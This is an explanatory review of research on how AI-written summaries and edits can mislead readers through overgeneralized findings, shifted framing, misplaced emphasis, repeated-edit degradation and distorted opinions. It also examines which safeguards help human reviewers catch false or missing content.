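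The argument assumes that every misleading answer contains some other error that explains why it misleads. The schema covers some answers in which every statement is true. When one scientist asked how diffractive optics are made, the system described their properties and uses instead. "None of it's wrong," the scientist said, but it didn't answer the question. This is classified as "question redirection". The schema also has entries for missing the main point and for verbosity, each of which eight scientists raised unprompted. But it has no obvious entry for an answer that spends several paragraphs on minor points and then states the main one briefly in its last line.

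People who want to protect readers may reasonably prefer the opposite approach. *Soft Deception by Design*, a set of conference slides on AI summaries of hotel reviews, cites the US Federal Trade Commission's standard for deception. Under that standard, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, so misleading people counts as a fault whatever the cause.

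The study shows only roughly how far its participants agreed. The scientists and the developer shared 20 of the 49 original labels, but two people can use the same label for different answers. In the later test, some scientists wanted full technical detail while others criticised the same level of detail as verbose. Complaints about emphasis may therefore be less consistent than complaints about facts.

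### Overgeneralized summaries of research

Annotators can agree much more closely if they look for specific changes in wording. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three ways a summary can make a finding sound broader than the source did. The examples in the table paraphrase theirs.

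| Change | Source | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From particular patients to a whole category | Patients in the trial who took aspirin had more blood clots than those who took enoxaparin | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin |
| From past to present tense | Drinking coffee did not cause significantly more extra heartbeats | Coffee does not significantly increase extra heartbeats |
| From description to recommendation | The results support a Mediterranean diet for heart patients | Doctors should consider the diet as a preferred approach |

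Peters and Chin-Yee found at least one broad conclusion of these kinds in 20 of 100 abstracts from medical journals. The next table shows the figures for summaries of the same abstracts, first with a simple request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
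| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Across the models that received both requests, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better when asked for accuracy. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, much as telling people not to think of something tends to make them think of it, but they did not test this.

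People also overgeneralize, so the abstracts alone are not a sufficient comparison. For 100 full-length medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also collected summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries as in the experts' (odds ratio 4.85, 95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Odds differ from probabilities, so if 30% of the experts' summaries had contained a broad conclusion, for example, this ratio would imply that about 68% of the AI summaries did.

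Two researchers coded the texts, and a third coded 100 of them without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Their agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95 on the kappa scale, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means coders agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. If two coders agree on 90% of texts and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.8. The coders in this study therefore agreed closely.

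However, they were agreeing about features such as tense and missing quantifiers, not about whether a reader would be misled. In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, a summary says weight-loss surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, when the abstract said "was associated". Few readers would decide differently because of that verb. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't assess whether the evidence justified the broader claims. They reasonably hold that someone who asks only for a summary should get the source's own conclusions, but the rates probably overstate how often these summaries would mislead anyone. The newest models they tested date from early 2025, so the rates may also differ for current ones.

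Automatic scoring can miss changes in how strongly a claim is stated. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), a language model simplified summaries of scientific papers and experts then revised the results. Automatic metrics generally scored the unrevised versions higher because their wording was closer to the source. But examples showed that the experts' edits could preserve how strongly the papers had stated their claims.

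### Changed framing in reviews and news

In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) measured framing by tone. A language model labelled each source and its summary positive, neutral or negative, and the researchers counted a change of framing whenever the two labels differed. The labels differed in 26.42% of cases on average across the models they tested, most of which were small or old.

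An earlier version of the study, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks down the changes in framing for 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Most changes were to or from neutral. The framing switched from positive to negative, or vice versa, in 0.1% to 4% of summaries, depending on the model and the type of text.

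A summary can receive a different sentiment label from the original review without being misleading. In one example, a customer praises a tablet at length, then complains about its storage and battery and decides to return it. The model labelled the review neutral and the summary negative. The summary includes what the customer liked, the problems and the decision to return the tablet, so it is arguably a fair account of a negative verdict.

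Alessa and colleagues also measured emphasis. They divided each source into thirds and flagged a summary if its text was clearly more similar to the first third than to the middle one. The final version reports this in 10.12% of cases. But in news, the most important information often comes first, so a good summary may favour the beginning too. To correct the imbalance, the researchers had a model summarise each third separately, at roughly equal length, and then combined the parts. The proportion of flagged summaries of product reviews rose from 7.0% to 15.1%, so either the method failed or the measure captures something other than uneven coverage.

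The evidence that framing affects readers comes from an experiment with 70 people. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that participants who read AI summaries of product reviews said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. UC San Diego describes this as making customers "32% more likely" to buy, but the difference is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of about 62%.

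This is a large effect, but the researchers chose summaries with extreme changes of framing, such as from negative to positive, and such reversals were rare in the breakdown. In the product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which might discourage people from buying. The experiment shows that a drastic change in framing can affect what people say they would buy, but it does not measure the effect of an average summary. No group read summaries written by people, so some of the effect could also come from reading any short summary instead of a full review.

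Two studies of reviews suggest that the errors may favour particular sellers. *Soft Deception by Design* reports that AI summaries made hotel reviews sound more positive on average, especially for low-quality hotels and those with few reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026) argue that Amazon's AI summaries give fake reviews too much weight because the summaries pick out common themes and fake reviews tend to resemble one another. If 20 fake reviews all praise a lamp's battery while 80 real customers each mention something different, the battery may become the summary's main theme. It would be true that reviewers praise the battery, but a fifth of the reviews would have most of the influence on the summary.

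### Too much detail in replies to patients

The Dartmouth analysis of AI-drafted replies to patients shows how emphasis can be uneven across a whole body of text. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) sorted the contents of replies into themes, and the table shows the percentage of replies that contained each one. The drafts come from three small models given minimal instructions.

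| Theme | Clinicians' replies | AI drafts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Treatment planning | 19% | 82% |
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% |

The drafts gave explanations and recommendations where clinicians would often have asked questions. In one case Dartmouth describes, a 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote that she constantly felt sick. The AI draft suggested that the drug might require changes to her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant. The advice about diet could be true, but it directs attention to the drug before anyone has ruled out a more important explanation.

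Seegmiller and colleagues also used a language model to estimate how much editing the drafts would need, and its judgments matched those of expert annotators 96% of the time. For real patients' messages, only about 7% of the content in the small models' drafts was also in the clinician's reply, and the drafts covered about 26% of that reply. The rest of the drafts' content was surplus, though not necessarily wrong.

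These figures are less damning when compared with how much clinicians differ from each other. On a separate set of partly synthetic messages, one clinician's reply covered only 25% of another's, and 26% of its own content matched. The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a description of the themes, covered 43% of a clinician's reply, and 20% of its draft matched. The draft included more of what the clinician wanted than a colleague's reply would have, but a slightly larger share of its content was surplus.

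A draft that differs from one doctor's reply isn't necessarily faulty, because another doctor's reply would differ about as much. For example, some clinicians leave out advice on what to do if symptoms change because they think its benefits don't outweigh the burden on patients. A summary of a patient's record is easier to judge because everyone can compare it with the same record. The editing figures are estimates, because the hospital did not use the drafts with patients.

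### Reducing these faults to the two old categories

Defenders of the two-category view can argue that emphasis and framing don't need a category of their own. On this argument, which is a reconstruction, a text can only mislead people by leading them to believe something that the source doesn't support. A scorer can write that belief down and check it like any other claim. The procedure has three steps:

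1. Write down what an ordinary reader would conclude from the summary.
2. Check whether the source supports that conclusion.
3. If it doesn't, record an implied false claim, or record missing content if an added caveat would have prevented the mistake.

This works well for overstatement. LLaMA 3.3 summarised a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide by calling the drug an effective and safe treatment for young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was only that, at two particular doses, the drug had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The summary's claim has no such limits, and a scorer can point to the sentence that makes it. Coders in Peters and Chin-Yee's study had high agreement, which suggests that scorers could find many such cases reliably.

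The procedure also works for the second migraine summary. Many readers would conclude from it that few patients had serious trouble with dizziness, although 15% stopped treatment because of dizziness. If the scorer accepts this as the natural reading, the summary implies a false claim, and a doctor who acts on that claim makes something very like a commission error.

If implied claims count as statements, fewer texts pass the four-part test for accepted degradation, because the test allows no false statements. The reduction therefore leaves fewer cases that need a third category, though how many fewer depends on the cases it can't handle.

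### Where the reduction fails

True sentences can give a false impression if they are in the wrong order. Suppose a patient became dizzy on Monday and started a tablet on Tuesday. A summary that reads "She started the tablet. She was dizzy." suggests that the tablet caused the dizziness, even though both sentences are true. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) introduces a benchmark of texts made up entirely of true statements, arranged to imply a false story.

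A scorer who checks each sentence separately would pass these texts. The reduction can still handle them if the scorer writes down the implied cause and checks it against the record, but the scoring unit is then at least a pair of sentences, which makes error rates harder to calculate. A ten-sentence summary has 45 pairs, and the order of any pair might suggest that one event led to another. Readers might also make other inferences, so there is no obvious total of opportunities for error to divide the number of errors by.

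Buried caveats are harder to classify. The first migraine summary mentions dizziness, but only at the end. Calling this missing content would be false, and an editor who took the label literally might add a second mention of dizziness and leave the order unchanged. Fixing the summary requires moving a sentence, without changing or adding any facts. As with the buried X-ray, a scorer could call the caveat missing from the opening only if there were a rule about what belongs there.

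A scorer could instead look for a false implied claim, such as "dizziness is a minor problem". But the trial report never stated how important the dizziness was. It only gave the dizziness as much prominence as the benefit, so the scorer has to check the claim by comparing emphasis in the two texts. That is still an assessment of emphasis, even if any fault is recorded as a false claim. It is also unclear how far the dizziness must move before the change counts as an error. If moving it from the first sentence to the last is an error, moving it to the second probably isn't, and scorers could reasonably disagree about the third.

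The clearest failure would be a summary that annotators agree is misleading without agreeing on which sentence misleads them. No published study seems to have tested for this directly. Existing studies measure agreement on particular features of the wording or on matches in content, which annotators can identify without judging the overall impression.

A simple experiment could fill the gap. Researchers could give ten doctors a patient's record and a summary of it, and ask whether the summary is misleading. Those who say yes would mark the words responsible and write down the false impression. Suppose nine say yes. If eight of them mark the same sentence, the reduction works for that summary. If they mark six different sentences but describe the same false impression, the fault is real but belongs to the text as a whole. If they describe different impressions, the problem may be that readers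 want different things from a summary, as the scientists who disagreed about detail did.

Even a clear fault of this kind is not necessarily the user's error. The participants in the shopping experiment who read an AI summary didn't have the original review, so they couldn't notice that the summary had changed its tone.

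## Whether accepted degradation is more than a sum of small errors

Accepted degradation needs its own category only if something is still wrong with a text after an editor has fixed every false and missing item in it. That remainder is the residual loss:

residual loss = quality of the reference standard − quality of the text after correction

If omission and commission are the only categories needed, the residual should be about zero, even when the separate losses don't add up neatly. For example, a summary that doubles a dose and omits the patient's kidney disease may be far more dangerous than one with either error alone, because weak kidneys can clear a drug more slowly. But correcting both errors removes the whole danger, leaving nothing for a third category to describe.

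### Planted errors in cover letters

Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter for a customer-service job in up to 20 minutes. When participants pressed a key, an assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. Two of every five suggestions contained one grammatical or spelling error planted by the researchers.

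Before writing, half of the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it works, including that a language model produces a list of suggestions and the platform filters them. The second group let more errors through. Rismani and colleagues had expected it to let fewer through, since drivers who understand the logic of adaptive cruise control are better at overriding it.

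| Average per participant | Told how to use it | Also told how it works | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of accepted suggestions with an error | 14.6% | 22.6% | p = .084 |
| Accepted suggestions with an error, per 100 words | 0.6 | 1.1 | p = .015 |
| Relevance to the job (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.83 | p = .398 |
| Flow and clarity (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 3.96 | p = .869 |
| Tone and style (1 to 5) | 4.17 | 4.04 | p = .954 |

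Participants could still correct a suggestion after accepting it, so the finished letters matter more. Grammarly, a grammar checker, proposed 1.6 corrections per 100 words for the first group's letters and significantly more for the second group's (t(46) = −2.316, d = 0.67). If correction rates were equally spread in both groups, that effect size implies about 2.3 per 100 words for the second group. In a 300-word letter, that is roughly seven corrections, compared with five for the first group. The result contradicted the prediction behind Rismani and colleagues' one-sided test, but it would also be significant in a two-sided test (p of about .025).

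This favours the view that two categories are enough. The letters got worse in their grammatical errors, which can be counted, while the ratings of everything else barely differed. An editor fixes a grammatical error the same way as a false statement, by changing particular words. After proofreading, the two sets of letters would differ little.

However, Rismani and colleagues planted only countable errors, and both groups used the assistant, so comparing them would not reveal whether it made all the letters blander. Some participants did complain that its suggestions sounded generic or robotic. With 24 people in each group, the ratings also have a margin of error of about half a point.

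Even the difference in counted errors is a little uncertain. In a pilot with eight people, the group that knew only how to use the assistant accepted the larger share of errors (22% against 11%). In the main experiment, two thirds of that group were native English speakers, compared with 42% of the other, and after adjustment for native language the difference in accepted errors per 100 words was no longer significant (p = .073). Grammarly's counts also included participants' own mistakes, and participants wrote about 60% of the text.

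Both groups chose faulty suggestions less often than the roughly 40% expected from picking at random. All the participants noticed that the suggestions contained errors, so those who let errors through didn't believe the assistant was flawless. They may have cared more about what a suggestion said than about its grammar.

### The arithmetic of drift

If gradual drift removes 1% of the remaining quality with each edit, the share of the original quality left after *n* edits is 0.99ⁿ.

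| Edits | Share that remains |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.0% |
| 5 | 95.1% |
| 10 | 90.4% |
| 20 | 81.8% |

A reviewer who objects only to losses of 5% or more will approve all twenty edits if she compares each version with the one before it, but will object at the sixth if she compares each version with the original.

A careful reviewer can therefore miss a large loss, but this alone doesn't make it a new kind of error. If the document began with 100 facts and the edits removed 18 of them one at a time, a scorer with the original could list all 18 as missing. The reviewer made ordinary omission errors that were hard to notice one edit at a time. Drift needs a category beyond omission and commission only if the text loses something that a scorer can't list.

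### Twenty edits to the same document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much real documents degrade when language models edit them repeatedly. The documents came from 52 fields and included ledgers, recipes and subtitles. Each task paired an edit with its reverse. For example, a model split an accounting ledger into files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merged them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the original serves as the reference.

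Ten of these round trips came to 20 edits. A program then compared the result with the original, item by item. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each counted for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%.

The best of the 19 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preserved 80.9% of the content on average. Claude 4.6 Opus preserved 73.1% and GPT 5.4 preserved 71.5%. Across all the models, the average loss was about half of the content. Gemini's score is almost exactly what a 1% loss per edit would produce.

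But most of the loss came from a few large errors. Laban and colleagues found that, on individual documents, the models made some round trips almost perfectly and lost a great deal in a few others. They called a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. Only 38% of Gemini's runs contained one, but critical failures caused 86% of its total loss. These figures imply that the runs with critical failures lost about 50 points to them, on average. All the smaller errors together removed about 3 points per run over 20 edits. The average score therefore seems to drift down steadily, although few individual documents can have declined that way.

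A constant rate of loss also predicts longer runs poorly. If GPT 5.4 had kept losing content at its average rate over the first 20 edits, about 19% would have remained after 100 edits, but about 59% did. In a smaller test, GPT 5.4 preserved 87% of the content when it repeated one kind of edit and 67% when the edits varied.

These results are evidence against drift as the main way documents get worse, at least for faults of this kind. A reviewer is much more likely to notice one drop of 10 points or more than a series of tiny ones. Even a large drop could still be hard to notice, because the leading models mostly altered content instead of deleting it, and alterations can leave a document's length unchanged. Deletion made up 22% to 27% of the loss for the two Claude models, compared with 70% to 73% for the two weakest models.

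The experiment can't rule out a residual loss, though, because the scoring program checked only the items it was built to compare. By design, it ignored the order of a recipe's ingredients, for example. The edits also had to be reversible, which excluded requests to improve the style. A model could have made a writer's prose blander without getting a lower score.

Nobody reviewed or approved these documents either. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, not a measure of what happens to users. It adds that products can include checks the experiment lacked. Newer models may also lose less, since OpenAI's models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% on this benchmark between releases 16 months apart.

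### Opinions that sound stronger

Evidence for a residual loss comes mainly from studies of opinion writing. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political proposals. An AI model then wrote its own version based on the writer's paragraph, their bullet points, or just their rating from 0 to 100 of how far they agreed. The researchers asked the writers to edit this version until it reflected their opinion.

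The writers changed only 23% of the AI paragraphs, mostly in small ways, and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing which were which. The main analysis left out AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own.

| How the writer came across | Change with AI, on a 100-point scale |
| --- | --- |
| Informative | +23.4 |
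| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

Whether this is degradation depends on the reference standard. The paragraphs became better written, but they gave readers a different picture of the people who had approved them. On a 0 to 100 scale of acceptability, writers rated seeming clearer at 80.8 and seeming more extreme at 35.0.

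The writer's own paragraph is also an imperfect measure of what the writer thinks, because people who write badly can sound unsure when they aren't. In 52% of the cases where writers preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better. The AI versions raised apparent confidence by 18.3 points for writers who had seemed unconfident, but by only 2.6 for those who already seemed confident. The AI model may have made hesitant writers sound more certain than they were, or it may have conveyed certainty they had failed to express.

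Some of the change could probably be itemised, because a model that receives only a number has to invent the reasons, and a scorer could list each reason the writer never gave. The cases in which the model had the writer's full paragraph are more informative. The average change across the 20 qualities, rated from 0 to 100, was 10.5 points when the model started from a number. It was still 6.0 when the model was told to improve the full paragraph, and 4.8 when it was told to rewrite it.

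Suppose a model removes "I think", "maybe", "it seems to me" and "I suppose" from the start of four of a writer's sentences. No single deletion makes a sentence false, and an editor might recommend any one of them, but together they make the writer sound certain. Röttger and colleagues didn't test whether changes like these account for their results.

### Whether writers notice

In a follow-up experiment with 669 new writers, Röttger and colleagues warned some of them that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme and to make other changes people dislike. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often the writers edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them. Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance probably doesn't explain why people accept these changes. But a general warning doesn't identify which sentence goes too far, so a writer could believe the warning and still miss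 the problem.

Some people also stop reading closely. Two participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of writing with AI suggestions, said they had read each suggestion in full until about the fourth sentence, then began to trust the assistant and accepted suggestions without reading to the end. This may help explain why people in the experiment by Hazra and colleagues edited AI-generated abstracts less than human-written ones, although the difference was only about 63 characters, or ten words.

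In other cases, people notice the loss and evidently accept it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use an AI model. The 27 who relied on it heavily rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice than people without AI rated theirs, but they were about as satisfied with the result.

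Essays that took no side were also 69% more common among the heavy users. This is a relative increase. For example, if 30% of the essays written without AI had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The difference doesn't prove that AI changed anyone's argument, because participants chose how much to use it. People with no firm view about money and happiness may have been more likely to let a model write the essay.

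### Edits that change the meaning

In a second study that avoided this problem, Abdulhai and colleagues had three AI models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars, each with an expert's feedback. They then compared these revisions with the students' own, but no writer approved the AI revisions.

The AI revisions moved further from the first drafts and tended to move in the same direction, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. When Abdulhai and colleagues asked for minimal edits, the models still cut pronoun use by 31% to 56%, whereas students typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. The main measure represented each essay's meaning as a set of numbers and calculated how far those numbers moved, so it shows how much a text changed but not whether it got worse.

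The individual examples are more useful for deciding whether the loss can be listed as separate errors. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Claude Haiku was supposed to correct the grammar, but it wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. This reverses the student's claim, and a scorer would record it as false content. The edit also removed "perhaps", and that deletion is harder to classify.

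Another student joked that the technology might sound like something out of *Back to the Future*. When asked to expand the essay, Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced the joke with a remark about futuristic fiction becoming "a tangible reality". Nothing in the new sentence is clearly false, and no reasonable list of required content would include the joke, but the essay sounds less like the student. A loss of voice is therefore more likely than a change of meaning to leave a residual that individual errors don't explain, because a change of meaning can often be traced to particular words that misreport the source.

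Abdulhai and colleagues found a change of emphasis in professional writing too. They compared reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, each of which had one review by a person and one that a detection tool classified as AI-generated. The AI-generated reviews put less emphasis on clarity and relevance and more on reproducibility and scalability, and their scores averaged about a point higher. Every comment in such a review could be correct even if the review emphasized the wrong things. But reviewers who have an AI model write their reviews may have different standards from those who don't, and the detection tool can make mistakes.

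### No study has all three parts

To measure a residual loss, a study needs users who accepted the work, a reference standard, and a list of the faults so that someone can correct them.

| Study | Did users accept the work? | Reference standard | Could the loss be itemised? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rismani and colleagues | Yes | Letters by other users of the same assistant | Yes, as errors in grammar and spelling |
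| Laban and colleagues | No users took part | The original document | Yes, by design |
| Röttger and colleagues | Yes, after a chance to edit | The writer's own paragraph | Probably in part, but they did not try |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, essays on money | Yes | Essays by people without AI | They did not try |
| Abdulhai and colleagues, revised essays | No | The student's draft and own revision | In some examples |
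| Abdulhai and colleagues, peer reviews | Presumably, since reviewers submitted them | A person's review of the same paper | Only as differences in the topics covered |

The researchers who itemised the loss chose tasks that made this easy, and those who found broader changes did not list the faults behind them. All of these results are therefore consistent with accepted degradation being either a sum of small errors or something more.

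### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would remove every itemised fault and then see whether anything was still wrong. With discharge summaries, it could work as follows:

1. A panel lists what each patient's summary must contain, before anyone has written one.
2. Some doctors review and sign AI drafts. Others, assigned at random, write summaries for the same patients without AI.
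3. Scorers mark every false statement and missing item in both sets.
4. An editor corrects the marked faults with as few changes as possible, and leaves the order and style alone.
5. Other doctors read the patient's record and both corrected summaries, without knowing how either was written, and choose the one they would rather receive.

The editor has to correct both sets, because doctors who write without AI also make mistakes. Correcting only the AI-assisted summaries would give them an unfair advantage that could hide a residual loss.

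If the judges chose each kind of summary about half the time, the categories of omission and commission would be enough for this task. If they chose the unaided summaries 60% of the time, something other than false and missing items would be making the AI-assisted ones worse. The researchers would need about 195 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference that large. It is also quite possible that the judges would prefer the AI-assisted summaries, given how much clearer readers found the AI paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study. In that case, there would be no degradation by this standard.

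A second group of judges should compare the summaries before correction. Suppose 70% of them preferred the unaided summaries, compared with 60% of the judges who saw the corrected versions. Correction would then have cut the unaided summaries' margin above 50% from 20 points to 10, so the itemised faults would account for about half of that margin.

Judges might recognise AI prose and mark it down for that reason alone, so the researchers should ask them to guess which summary was AI-written and check whether the guesses predict their choices. They should also ask each judge what was wrong with the rejected summary. If most judges gave the same answer, such as that a follow-up test was in the wrong place, the hospital could add a rule about it to the list of required content, and the residual would shrink. A residual that remained after several rounds of this would be much better evidence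 for a third category than one that disappeared after the first new rule.

The researchers could test for drift by repeating the comparison after one, five and twenty rounds of AI revision. If the judges' preference for the unaided summaries grew with each round even after correction, the edits would be doing cumulative damage beyond the listed faults.

An easier version could build on Röttger and colleagues' design. Writers whose full paragraph went to the AI model would mark every claim in its version that they didn't hold, or held less strongly. An editor would correct those claims, and new readers would rate the result. If the writers still came across as more extreme than in their own paragraphs, the cause would have to be something they couldn't find by checking one claim at a time.

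## Whether the type of error predicts which safeguard works

One practical reason to classify errors is that different errors may need different safeguards. The table shows which safeguard is expected to help with each type of error. These matches are inferred from the definitions.

| Fault in the draft | Expected safeguard | Example in a discharge summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| False content | Marking doubtful passages | Highlighting "10 mg" so that the doctor checks the dose |
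| Missing content | A list of required items | A box for allergies that the doctor has to tick |
| Accepted degradation | Comparison with the source or an earlier version | Showing every change since the first version |

The matches between error types and safeguards depend on where the fault is, not on why the user overlooks it. But if Skitka is right that both original errors come from reduced vigilance, anything that makes users more vigilant should reduce both, and the type of error should matter much less.

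### Training, a second person and the word "Verify"

Skitka tested three general remedies in a second version of the simulated-flight experiment. The 144 students formed 96 crews, half of them students working alone and half of them pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed all the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and also did multiplication problems. The aid again failed silently six times and gave six wrong directives.

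Skitka told one group of crews that they could check the aid's directives and a second group that they had to. She told a third group to check every directive and taught them about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all crews saw the word "Verify" beside each directive.

Crews made an average of 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors. Neither the second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly changed either number. Training made a significant difference only to commission errors:

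| Training | Average commission errors (of 6) |
| --- | --- |
| Told that they could check | 3.84 |
| Told that they must check | 3.31 |
| Told about both kinds of error | 2.59 |

This experiment appears to be the source of the common claim that training reduces commission errors but not omission errors. It supports the first half of the claim for this task, since training about both errors cut commission errors by about a third compared with the first group. The second half is too strong, because the experiment had only about a one in four chance of detecting a cut of the same proportion in omission errors. That estimate assumes about 32 crews per type of training and the spread of scores that Skitka reports. About half of the participants made no omission errors, which also left less room for improvement.

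The effect of training also depends on what it teaches. In the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who learned how the writing assistant worked let more errors through.

The "Verify" prompt could hardly have reduced omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid gave a directive. It also appeared with both correct and wrong directives, so it did not indicate which ones to check. The result for pairs is harder to generalise, because the second student had other work to do. A pharmacist whose only job is to check the doses in discharge summaries might do better.

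### Warnings about AI errors

Warnings are another general remedy. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify pictures of fictional tissue samples as positive or negative for a disease, depending on which of two colours was more common. An AI system labelled all 60 samples, 10 of them incorrectly. The table shows how often participants misclassified those ten.

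| Warning | With the warning | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong" | 13% | 29% |
| General statement that AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 30% |
| The same general statement, in a repeat experiment | 32% | 35% |

The difference in the last row was not significant. Participants in that experiment who classified the samples without AI got only 4% of them wrong, so the warning left most of the harm in place. The warning seemed to help later, when everyone worked without the AI system. Participants who had seen it then misclassified 15% of such samples, compared with 24% for those who had not.

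Wording also affected the results. People who were told that the system was right 80% of the time, the same information as in the first warning, had an error rate of 20%. This was not significantly different from the rate with the first warning or with no information.

In the second and third experiments, Vicente and Matute also compared a system that wrongly labelled healthy samples positive with one that wrongly labelled diseased samples negative. The type of AI error had no significant effect on participants' errors or on how well the warning worked. Both systems displayed a label for every sample, so participants who followed a wrong label made a commission error whether it was "positive" or "negative". The experiments therefore can't show whether a warning has the same effect on omission errors, in which people fail to notice something that an AI system never mentioned.

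### Why a highlight can't point to a gap

Highlighting has the same limitation as the "Verify" prompt. The software typically estimates how uncertain the model was about each word or claim and colours the doubtful ones, so it cannot flag that a discharge summary never mentions penicillin.

Williams (2026) concludes in *From Process to Evidence* that if an AI system misses a binding precedent when drafting a legal document, the lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the work. New York's model court rule requires careful review of AI-assisted filings, but the only fault it specifically requires users to rule out is fabricated material. A lawyer could do that by checking every citation and still miss the precedent.

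Williams's conclusion is too strong when someone can list what the draft should contain without writing it again. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using language models that check clinical notes against consultation transcripts. They made pairs of notes that differed by one fault, then measured how often a model gave the faulty note the lower score. A result of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across eight setups, the results were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

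Rewording the instructions did not make the models usefully better at finding omissions. Performance improved when the model first listed the facts established in the consultation and then checked whether each was in the note. The more sensitive of two versions flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and 6.2% of notes without a fault. Having the list accounted for about a third of the improvement, and giving a separate verdict on each fact accounted for the rest.

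If people work the same way, a box to tick for each item should help them more than a list in the margin, but they may not. The doctors in Biro and colleagues' simulation missed serious errors of omission and commission at similar rates, so they may have less need for a remedy aimed specifically at omissions.

*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a prototype that applies the idea to human reviewers. The prototype compares a summary of a witness's testimony with a list of facts from the testimony. It shows the reviewer which facts the summary leaves out and highlights statements that the testimony doesn't support. In one example, a summary said that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million, but the witness had mentioned only the amount.

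Both of Fox and colleagues' methods failed when someone had removed a fact from its proper place but it still appeared elsewhere in the note, usually under a different heading. Checking against a list only tests whether the fact is in the note, so it would also pass a summary that mentions the six-week X-ray only under the blood results, where it is easy to miss. This supports treating misplaced emphasis as a separate problem, at least when choosing a safeguard.

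### Highlighted errors and listed omissions

An experiment by MIT and the consultancy Accenture combined marks on possible errors with a list of omissions. Fortune (2024) reports that 140 of Accenture's research professionals took part. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* says they wrote two summaries of company profiles, starting from text by ChatGPT. One group received plain text. A second saw possible errors marked in orange and, below the text, a list in blue of information that was in the prompt but not in ChatGPT's answer. A third saw the same marks and list, plus purple marks on text that was probably correct.

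| Group | Omissions detected | Extra time compared with plain text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain text | 17% | – |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| The same, plus probably correct text | 48% | 43% and 61% on the two tasks |

The tool in this experiment listed omissions, though people often describe the experiment as one on highlighting. The experiment therefore fits the prediction that a safeguard needs to mark false content and list missing content.

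The list also seems to have helped more than the marks did. The plain-text group missed 83% of omissions, 80% more than the group with the list, which missed 46%. For errors, the plain-text group missed 31% more than the groups with labels in the first task and 10% more in the second. However, the orange marks only flagged statements that might be wrong, while the blue list gave participants the missing text. Even with that text, they missed about half of the omissions.

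The experiment can't separate the effects of the two safeguards, because no group received only the marks or only the list. The colours also came partly from human work, so they may have been more accurate than a real tool's.

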